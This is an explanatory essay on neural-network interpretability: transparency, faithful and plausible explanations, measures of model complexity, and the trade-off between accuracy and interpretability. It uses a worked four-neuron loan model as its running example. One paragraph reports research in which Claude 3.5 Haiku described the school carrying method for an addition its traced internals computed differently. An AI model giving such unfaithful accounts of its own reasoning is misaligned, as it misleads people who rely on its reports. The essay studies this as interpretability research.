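# Model Complexity and Interpretability in Neural Networks, and Whether Interpretability Can Be Measured

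## What it means to interpret a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. These networks recognise faces in photographs, estimate credit risk and produce the text of chat assistants. Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how such a network produces its outputs. People often say that more complex networks are less interpretable. Whether that is true depends on what "complexity" and "interpretability" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

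A neural network is hard to understand even for people who can inspect all of it. They can print every number it contains and record every intermediate result for any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likens this data to a perfect map of a person's brain, with an electrode on every neuron. But these numbers do not explain how the network works, and they are little help in predicting how a language model will respond to a new prompt. Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

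### Parameters, activations and training

A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights and constants, called the network's parameters, stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

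Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. An algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text. According to Quanta Magazine, such a model has billions or trillions of parameters, and the process is repeated trillions of times. Developers then refine the model by training it on selected examples and rewarding outputs they want, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training. No one writes down how to do the task at any stage. As OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

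Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. An attention step carries information between positions, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" stands for. A block of neurons then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these lists as a shared channel through which all the components exchange information.

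### A loan model written twice

An invented example is small enough to show what is at stake. A lender decides on loans from three facts: the applicant's monthly income, the monthly repayments on existing debts, and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. The model could be a rule list:

1. If the applicant missed more than two payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if repayments exceed 40% of income, refuse.
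3. Otherwise, approve.

A network with four neurons can make the same decisions. I stands for income and R for repayments, both in thousands of euros, and M stands for missed payments. Each neuron outputs its sum in the table if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

| Neuron | Sum | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | R − 0.4I + M − 2 | added |
| B | −R + 0.4I − M + 2 | subtracted |
| C | R − 0.4I − M + 2 | added |
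| D | −R + 0.4I + M − 2 | added |

The network refuses the loan if the total is above zero. Take an applicant who earns €3,000, repays €1,500 and has missed one payment. Neurons A and D output 0, B outputs 0.7 and C outputs 1.3, so the total is 0.6 and the network refuses. The rule list refuses too, since the repayments are half the income. In fact the two models agree on every possible applicant. A minus B always equals (R − 0.4I) + (M − 2), and C plus D equals the gap between those two quantities, which makes the total exactly twice the larger of them. It is above zero only when the applicant breaks one of the two limits. (These weights are hand-picked; training would give untidier numbers and probably a less exact match.)

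### Transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, gives reasons to be careful about calling the rule list the interpretable model of the two, even though it looks that way. Lipton found that authors used the word for quite different properties, often without defining it, and he sorted these properties into two groups. Transparency means a person can understand how the model works. Post-hoc explanation covers what else one can learn from a trained model, even if its workings stay opaque.

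A model is transparent as a whole, or simulatable, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The rule list meets this standard, and so does the network, since the sums above take a minute with a pencil. A list of two thousand rules would not. Lipton concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large model may need little work for a single prediction, since a tree may have thousands of branches while any one case passes through a dozen. Billa et al. (2026) still use this notion in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, where they limit the depth of the decision trees they compare so that a person can follow them.

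Transparency can also apply to a model's parts. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Every line of the rule list is a policy that a loan officer could state, but neuron C has no such intuitive meaning. It rises with the applicant's debts and also as the payment record gets cleaner. Since the network adds C to the total, a clean record seems to count towards refusal, but for the applicant above, neuron B cancels this effect. Parts that are easy to understand can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

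Finally, transparency can mean understanding the training algorithm. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Lipton remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

### The parts of larger networks

Large networks contain many neurons like C. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and because such neurons are common, researchers often look for meaning in other units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation"; it may correspond to a pattern across many neurons instead of to one. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is in dispute for large language models, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. (The loan network mixes its inputs without any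 such shortage, having four neurons for two limits.)

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. The search for features and circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. It does not fit neatly on either side of Lipton's division, since it often starts from a finished, opaque network but aims for the understanding of mechanism that he called transparency.

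### Local, global and faithful explanations

Other post-hoc explanations do not describe how the model works. A lender with an opaque model can show the applicant similar past cases, or have a second model write a sentence of justification. Lipton considers it an advantage that such explanations need not reduce predictive performance. He adds that people are interpretable only in this way, if at all, since they may make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

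Many such explanations are local, meaning that they concern one output or a small neighbourhood of inputs. A common technique is to compute how the output would change if each input changed slightly. Around the applicant above, the loan network's total equals 2R − 0.8I, which omits missed payments. This formula is correct for this applicant, because one missed payment more or fewer does not change the total. It is wrong as a description of the whole model, which refuses anyone who misses three payments.

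A global explanation covers a model's behaviour across a whole class of inputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the difference to a change in researchers' questions. Researchers studying large networks had earlier asked why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems. A comprehensive explanation covers everything a model does. The rule list explains all of the loan network's decisions, but that network has only twenty parameters.

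An explanation can also be easy to understand and false. Suppose the lender trains a language model on old letters from loan officers and has it write the refusals. The applicant might read that she has not been in her job long enough. This reason is clear and believable, but length of employment is not one of the three inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

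Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so the traced account may be incomplete, but the school method is a poor description of the paths they found.

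Faithfulness is hard to test. Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who could tell would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring whether it helps users. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to what drove the output. The remaining tests are indirect, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, they rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

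One such test is fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation, run as a model itself, gives the same decision as the network. The rule list scores 100% against the loan network, but the network computes four mixed sums, whereas the list checks missed payments and then debts. Whether the list is faithful therefore depends on how much detail one demands. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask only that an explanation identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, without listing every internal step. The rule list does well by that standard, although the network has no such order of checking.

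Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose something because it is an approximation, so they propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as present or absent. The rule "refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income" would then be faithful for applicants with at most two missed payments and unreliable for the rest. They apply the same tests to supposedly transparent models. Many researchers had assumed that attention weights were inherently interpretable because they seem to show which words influence the model's output, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

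### Interpretable to whom, and for what

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An explanation of such a decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*.

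The table of four neurons is a formula of that kind. It is complete and perfectly faithful, but most applicants could not use it, whereas an engineer could reduce it to the rule list in a few minutes. The refused applicant needs to know only that the loan would have been approved with repayments of €1,200 or less. A regulator checking for discrimination needs a different explanation, because this one covers a single case.

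*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, from those who build it to those whose records it was trained on. People in different roles can have conflicting interests. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. This fear has some basis, since Lipton notes that the credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian publish guides to improving credit ratings and acknowledge that people can manipulate them.

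Purpose matters even when the reader is the same. An engineer who only wants to predict decisions can use either loan model. But if the lender raises the debt limit from 40% to 45% of income, the engineer changes one number in the rule list and has to change the 0.4 in all four neurons of the network. If the engineer misses one, the network no longer matches the rule list.

Interpretability is therefore a relation between a model, a reader and a purpose, and a measure has to specify all three. Some definitions already do part of this. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, so understanding can be tested. Tomsett and colleagues credit Dhurandhar and colleagues with the first formal, quantifiable definition, which rates a procedure by how well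 a chosen target, human or machine, performs on a specific task. A definition alone does not provide a workable measure for a network with billions of parameters. It also remains open whether greater complexity reduces interpretability for a given reader and purpose, and whether interpretability can be given a number that allows fair comparison between networks.

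## What makes a neural network complex

Whether complex networks are harder to explain depends on how one measures complexity. People usually count parameters. Researchers have also measured how many inputs a model uses and how strongly these interact, the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs, and how precisely the weights have to be set. Some of these measures describe the function, meaning which output goes with which input, and others describe the particular network that computes it. The same model can score high on one measure and low on another.

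### The number of parameters

The loan network has twenty parameters, five for each neuron. Replacing neuron A with two copies of itself, each with half the effect on the total, gives a network with twenty-five parameters that makes exactly the same decisions. A million such replacements give a network with about five million parameters that still only checks missed payments and debts. An engineer who noticed the copies could explain it as briefly as before.

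Trained networks contain redundancy that is less obvious. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) cite research on deleting weights and on training small networks to imitate large ones, and conclude that the amount of information in a trained network is partly independent of its parameter count.

Networks with the same number of parameters can also react very differently to the same change in their weights. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons each to tell two handwritten digits apart. Some networks had an easy pair of digits, and others had to separate 7 from 9. The researchers then replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The networks for the easy pair stayed fairly accurate, while those for the hard pair fell to chance.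 The hard-pair networks became accurate again if enough of the smallest weights were deleted first, so the signs of the larger weights held most of what these networks had learned.

### Inputs and interactions

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure complexity from a model's predictions alone, which lets them compare a decision tree with a linear model or a network. They split the prediction into parts:

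f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + IA(x)

Here f₀ is the average prediction. Each fⱼ is the main effect of one input, a curve that gives the average change in the prediction as that input varies. IA(x) is the remainder, which comes from interactions between inputs.

The simplest of their measures is the number of inputs used. They replace an input's value with one from another case and count the input if any prediction changes. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

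IAS = Σ (f(x) − f_main(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

The sums run over the data, and f_main is f₀ plus all the main effects. The result is zero if each input acts independently of the others. In the loan network, the effect of repayments depends on the number of missed payments. Another €100 of repayments raises the total by 0.2 for the applicant with one missed payment, but would not change it if she had missed five.

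The last measure, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each input's main effect with straight segments, with more weight given to influential inputs. The approximation must capture 95% of the main effect's variance, and a straight line has a complexity of 1.

These quantities matter for explanation because one curve per input fully describes a model without interactions. With interactions, an average curve can mislead, since the same input may raise the prediction in some cases and lower it in others. A complete decomposition has up to 2ᵖ parts for p inputs. That limit is eight for the loan network and more than 10²⁴ for the superconducting materials data set that Molnar and colleagues used, which has 81 inputs.

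Molnar and colleagues also report some odd scores. On the superconductor data, a decision tree only two levels deep had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. On data about abalone, a kind of sea snail, another two-level tree had a main effect complexity of 3.0, against 1.7 for the forest, although it used a single input and had at most four leaves. Such a tree is easy to read, but the measures ignore a model's structure, as they acknowledge. The rule list and the loan network would therefore get identical scores for their decisions. The measures concern what an explanation has to cover, but a reader's difficulty also depends on how the model is written.

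### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a function g, the program must give the right output for every input:

K(g) = min { length of p : U(p, x) = g(x) for all x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a universal machine U, which can run any program. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The rule list, the loan network and its five-million-parameter version all make the same decisions, so they have the same complexity as decision functions.

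The choice of machine changes a function's complexity by at most a constant. If one machine can simulate another with a program of c bits, it can run any program written for the other with about c extra bits. This constant does not depend on the function, so it becomes negligible for very complex functions. It can still determine which of two particular networks counts as simpler, because someone could choose a machine that has one of them built in as a single instruction.

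Worse, no program can compute K. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program, including the first, would be much shorter than a billion bits (if not, choose a larger number). It would therefore print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

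Upper bounds on complexity are easy to get, since any compressed file together with its decompressor provides one. Lower bounds are limited, because a given formal system cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Researchers can therefore show that a large network is simpler than it looks, but they cannot rule out a much shorter description.

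Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, nevertheless builds a theory of explanation on K, taking it to correspond to the minimum cognitive resources needed to understand a function's behaviour. This is a substantial assumption, and it fits some simple cases poorly.

### A hash function and a random table

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Its steps are public and its program fits on a few pages, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Yet changing one character of the file scrambles the whole output, and for a secure function nobody knows a practical way to find a file with a given output. If a trained network computed such a function, engineers could name the function and describe its mechanism completely, but they would still have to run it to predict its output.

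Finzi and colleagues prove a formal version of this for pseudorandom generators, cryptographic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. The shortest description of the output is little longer than the seed. But the output is practically indistinguishable from coin tosses to an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't have the seed.

A random lookup table has the opposite problem. Suppose a function takes the answers to twenty yes/no questions, and a coin toss sets its output for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, close to the maximum for a function of this kind, but the only thing to understand about it is that the outputs are random. A complete explanation would have to reproduce the table, although looking up any single output takes seconds.

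Kolmogorov complexity fails here because it counts noise and structure alike, and in the case of the hash function because it ignores the cost of running the program. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of data, epiplexity, that deals with both. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P

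The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term is the randomness left over. Random data and pseudorandom data both have an epiplexity close to zero, because no program within the limit does appreciably better than treating them as coin tosses. (Measures of interpretability built on description length have to deal with the same two problems.)

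### A tree with 100,000 leaves

A decision tree can be hard to check as a whole, despite its reputation for being readable. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it cannot test whether repayments exceed 40% of income. To make the same decisions as the rule list for every whole-euro income up to €50,000, it needs a separate repayment limit for each income. With an "approve" leaf and a "refuse" leaf for each limit, the tree has about 100,000 leaves. A single decision is easy to follow because any one applicant passes through about eighteen comparisons, but checking the whole policy means reading 50,000 limits.

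The tree and the twenty-parameter network make identical decisions for these applicants, so measures based on the function alone cannot distinguish them. The number of parameters ranks them correctly here. But once a reader notices that every limit is 40% of the corresponding income, the tree can be reduced to the rule list. A tree of the same size with arbitrary limits could not be reduced this way. Kolmogorov complexity captures this difference between the two trees, which counting leaves would miss.

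### A training script

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Once trained, that network consists of millions of weights. The code, data and random seed determine those weights exactly, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time, so together they describe the network completely. Lillicrap and Kording write that practitioners understand such code well, but that they know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network works.

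A description of a trained network by its training algorithm and data need not be short, because the data may be enormous. AlphaZero's description is short because it learned to play games without any examples of human play, using only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. By Kolmogorov's definition, its large, superhuman network therefore contains very little information, a result that Finzi and colleagues consider clearly irrelevant.

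Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding requires a compact description. They note that three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. A short program could do it by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would never finish in practice. Go lacks a description that is both short and quick to use. A neural network's training script is also short but slow to use, since one has to repeat the whole training run to get anything out of it.

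### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set, regardless of how they came about. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. Around the trained weights, consider all nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, roughly as

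V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases there is an additional logarithmic factor.) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues describe it informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

For example, if a model with two parameters has loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so far more settings have loss below ε, and λ is only 1/4. In classical statistical models with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so 2λ can serve as an effective number of parameters. In neural networks, λ is usually less than d/2.

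The loan network shows why, because doubling the weights and constant of neuron A and halving its effect on the total leaves the output unchanged. Each of the four neurons allows one such adjustment, so the network has at most sixteen effective parameters instead of twenty, and λ is at most 8 instead of 10. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reduction of one parameter per neuron for networks with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. In the paper's general formula, λ grows with the number of neurons only up to a limit, beyond which extra neurons add parameters but no effective complexity.

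Exact values are rarely available for larger networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides only upper bounds. Researchers usually estimate λ by repeatedly nudging the weights at random, while pulling them back towards the trained values, and averaging the rise in loss. Lau and colleagues found this accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these were purely linear networks, whose true values are known. They also found that training the image classifier ResNet18 with higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, although the architecture stayed the same and the training loss reached zero in most runs.

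Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right. Their networks learned addition with wraparound, as on a clock face. The memorising solution had a higher λ than the general one, and estimates of λ tracked the shift between them during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar findings that use description length as the measure. Researchers had earlier explained a general solution of this kind by working out the circuit that a one-layer transformer uses for such arithmetic. This suggests that solutions with lower effective complexity can be easier to explain, though this task has an unusually neat solution.

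### Compressibility

If the weights need little precision, it should be possible to store them in fewer bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make this connection exact for codes that first describe a model and then use it to encode n data points. They prove that there is such a code whose excess over the ideal length is approximately λ log n, where classical theory gives (d/2) log n. A less formal argument covers rounding the weights of a trained network. The number of bits needed per weight, for a tolerated rise in loss ε, should be about

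(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They tested this on Pythia, a family of research language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For snapshots taken during training, they found the smallest number of distinct weight values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This number increased almost linearly with the estimated λ over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded some snapshots from the fit. The relationship was looser when they instead compressed the models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

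The result is weaker than the fit suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and plotting compressibility against training time gives similar curves, so the correlation could partly reflect a shared trend. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. Under the formula, they would imply less than a millionth of a bit per weight at the tolerance used. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic for large networks and find that they depend on the estimator's settings, so they compare snapshots of one model and keep those settings fixed.

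Compressing a network does not necessarily make it understandable. Lillicrap and Kording reported that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions were not understandable to humans in any meaningful sense.

### Which measures could track difficulty of explanation

The number of parameters sets an upper limit on a network's complexity, because a list of the weights is always a complete description and λ cannot exceed half the number of parameters. How far a network falls below that limit depends on its task and its training. A model with many parameters may still use only a small circuit for a given task if most of its weights are zero, so parameter count alone cannot measure how hard a network is to explain.

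Kolmogorov complexity sets a lower limit on the length of any exact explanation that a machine could run as a program. This limit may be far shorter than any explanation a person could use. The number of inputs and the strength of their interactions are more practical guides for models like the loan network, whose inputs each mean something on their own. They would probably be of little use for language models, where a prompt may contain thousands of tokens and the effect of each depends on the others.

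The local learning coefficient is the most plausible measure for comparing stages in the training of one network, provided the estimates are sound. But it measures how much training has fixed in the weights, regardless of what was fixed. A network that computed a hash function with a few thousand precise weights would have a lower coefficient than a huge one that had memorised a random table, even though a reader could sum up the table in a sentence and not the hash function. A better measure would have to leave out noise and account for how much computation a reader can do. Epiplexity does both, but Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, and a score for the data does not directly measure how hard the resulting network is to explain.

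## Whether accurate models have to be hard to interpret

People who call complex models hard to explain often add that the complexity buys accuracy. If that is right, anyone who insists on a readable model has to accept more mistakes. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Flexible kinds of model, which can represent many different functions, fit data better than restricted kinds.
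2. Flexible kinds of model are harder to understand.
3. So accuracy costs interpretability.

### Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman made an influential version of this argument in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which described two cultures among people who analyse data. Most statisticians assumed a formula for how nature had produced the data and estimated the formula's coefficients. A minority, many of them computer scientists, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, but he thought their models gained accuracy by giving up simplicity, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma.

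He illustrated it with grades, giving a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, and one branch confirmed a judge's suspicions about a slow district. He gave a random forest, which combines perhaps a hundred trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Breiman based the prediction grades on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all of them. It misclassified 3.4% of handwritten or printed letters, compared with 12.4% for the tree, and 2.9% of breast cancer cases, compared with 5.9%. On diabetes the difference was small, 24.2% against 25.3%. He based the interpretability grades on his own impressions. He also tested only one way of growing a readable tree, so the comparison cannot show that every readable model would be less accurate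 than the forest.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated the argument with a chart for its explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. The chart plots performance against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate, unexplainable end, decision trees at the opposite end, and about a dozen techniques in between. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the chart notional and cite no data for it, and a slide in DARPA's industry-day presentation also labels the explainability axis "notional", so the positions are somebody's judgement. Gunning and Aha held that explainability has to be measured in experiments with users, and the programme's first formal evaluations did not take place until autumn 2018.

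Other researchers copied the chart anyway. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, includes its own version, which it describes as a tentative representation inspired by previous work, but it also warns that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published an article urging people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models, whose workings nobody can follow. She doubted that this would usually reduce accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) specifies that her claim applies to tabular data, which have a row for each case and a column for each named input, and to noisy outcomes, which the inputs do not fully determine. Loan repayment is noisy because two applicants with identical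 records may differ in whether they repay. Rudin holds that very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones on most problems of this kind.

Her own example is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, which she joined in 2007. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods her team tried improved on logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability. Power engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data, which made the final predictions more accurate.

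Rudin also thinks that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. He had in mind linear models and trees from his own CART algorithm, which chooses one split at a time without checking whether the finished tree is the best of its size. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree and often find it within minutes. A generalised additive model is another option. It keeps the one curve per input from Molnar and colleagues' decomposition but leaves out the interactions. In a linear model of reoffending, the prediction changes by the same amount with every year of age, while an additive model can show the risk falling and then levelling off, and a person can still read the effect of age from a graph.

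### Rashomon sets

Examples like the manholes do not explain why a simple model should so often be good enough. Rudin's explanation starts from an observation of Breiman's. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a linear formula, and many of the resulting formulas typically have errors within 1% of the lowest, though each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. For a class of models F with lowest achievable loss L*, the Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a tolerance ε of it:

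R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Breiman used the effect against statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from one well-fitting formula. Semenova, Rudin and Parr used it to argue that if many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. As Rudin summarises the derivation, it needs two conditions:

- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of models, meaning some good model together with every model in F within a distance δ of it.
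- A simpler class inside F approximates F well, so that every such ball contains at least one simple model.

The simple model in the ball then belongs to the Rashomon set, so it is accurate to within ε. If the set contains several separate balls, it contains at least that many accurate simple models.

Noise makes the first condition likely. When outcomes are noisy, the measured loss varies more from sample to sample, and complex models that fit one sample closely do worse on the next. The analyst then has to use a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good.

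The lender's decision tree, for example, needs about 10,000 leaves to reproduce the 40% rule exactly for monthly incomes up to €5,000. A tree with fifty income bands of €100 needs only about a hundred, and each of its repayment limits is within €20 of the exact one. If the lender wanted to predict defaults rather than copy the rule, the small tree would probably do as well as the large one. Illness and job loss cause many defaults, and a €20 difference in repayments would hardly matter by comparison.

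The proof depends heavily on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that simple models suffice and is hard to check in advance. Researchers can now list or describe entire Rashomon sets for decision trees and generalised linear models, but many of those models are already readable. The proof also concerns simpler functions, which are not necessarily easy to understand. For example, a polynomial of degree five in eighty inputs is simpler than one of degree ten, but still too complex for a person to read.

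### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a more general analysis that allows for both Breiman's results and Rudin's. They assume that someone has divided the available models, H, into those that count as interpretable for a given task and audience, H_I, and the rest, without defining interpretability themselves. The models in H are written representations, so H_I can include the rule list but not the loan network, even though both make the same decisions. They then examine what happens to accuracy when an algorithm has to choose from H_I.

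A trained model's expected error on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from the algorithm seeing only a limited sample, which may lead it to choose the wrong model. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce the approximation error, because the best interpretable model is already in H. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class gives the algorithm fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

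Suppose the flexible class has an approximation error of 2 percentage points and an estimation error of 5, while the interpretable class has 4 and 2. The interpretable model then has the lower total error, at 6 points compared with 7. Now suppose we collect more data, and estimation error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as in the standard bound.

| Training data | Flexible class | Interpretable class |
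|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 4 times as much | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 100 times as much | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 |

The two classes perform equally well at 2.25 times the original sample size, and the flexible class performs better beyond that. As the sample grows, its lead approaches 2 points, the difference in approximation error. If the two classes had the same approximation error, the flexible class would never take the lead in this example. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon argument as the case in which the interpretable class adds little approximation error relative to how much it reduces estimation error.

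The bound behind the square root is

estimation error ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/p)) / m)

where m is the number of training examples, p is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. This is a worst-case guarantee. A particular algorithm may do much better with a flexible class than the bound suggests, and then the restriction gains less than it does in the table. The bound can also be improved when the class contains a model that makes almost no errors. Estimation error may then fall in proportion to the sample size itself, so that four times the data would cut 5 points to 1.25 instead of 2.5. A flexible class that contains a nearly perfect model thus benefits twice over a restricted class that doesn't.

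Finding an interpretable model can also take more computing time than finding an uninterpretable one. Consider rules of the form "refuse if A and B, or C and D, or E and F", with any number of conditions in each of the three groups. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form, even when one exists. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule in a different form, a list of clauses that must all hold, each satisfied by any one of three conditions. But with twenty yes/no inputs there are 64,000 candidate clauses, so the algorithm may produce a list far too long to read even when a readable, accurate rule exists.

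### Benchmarks on tabular data

The extra computing time also appears in practice. In the benchmark by Billa et al., an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree algorithm. Its trees had fewer nodes and were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

In that benchmark, Billa et al. tested nine interpretable methods on 137 real data sets where the task was to predict a number, and seven on 79 with a yes/no outcome. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) came first at predicting numbers. An EBM is an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees and can add terms for selected pairs of inputs. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did nearly as well. Linear models and ordinary decision trees were in the bottom group, which supports Rudin's complaint that Breiman had judged readable models by weak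 examples. The EBM also led slightly on yes/no outcomes, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

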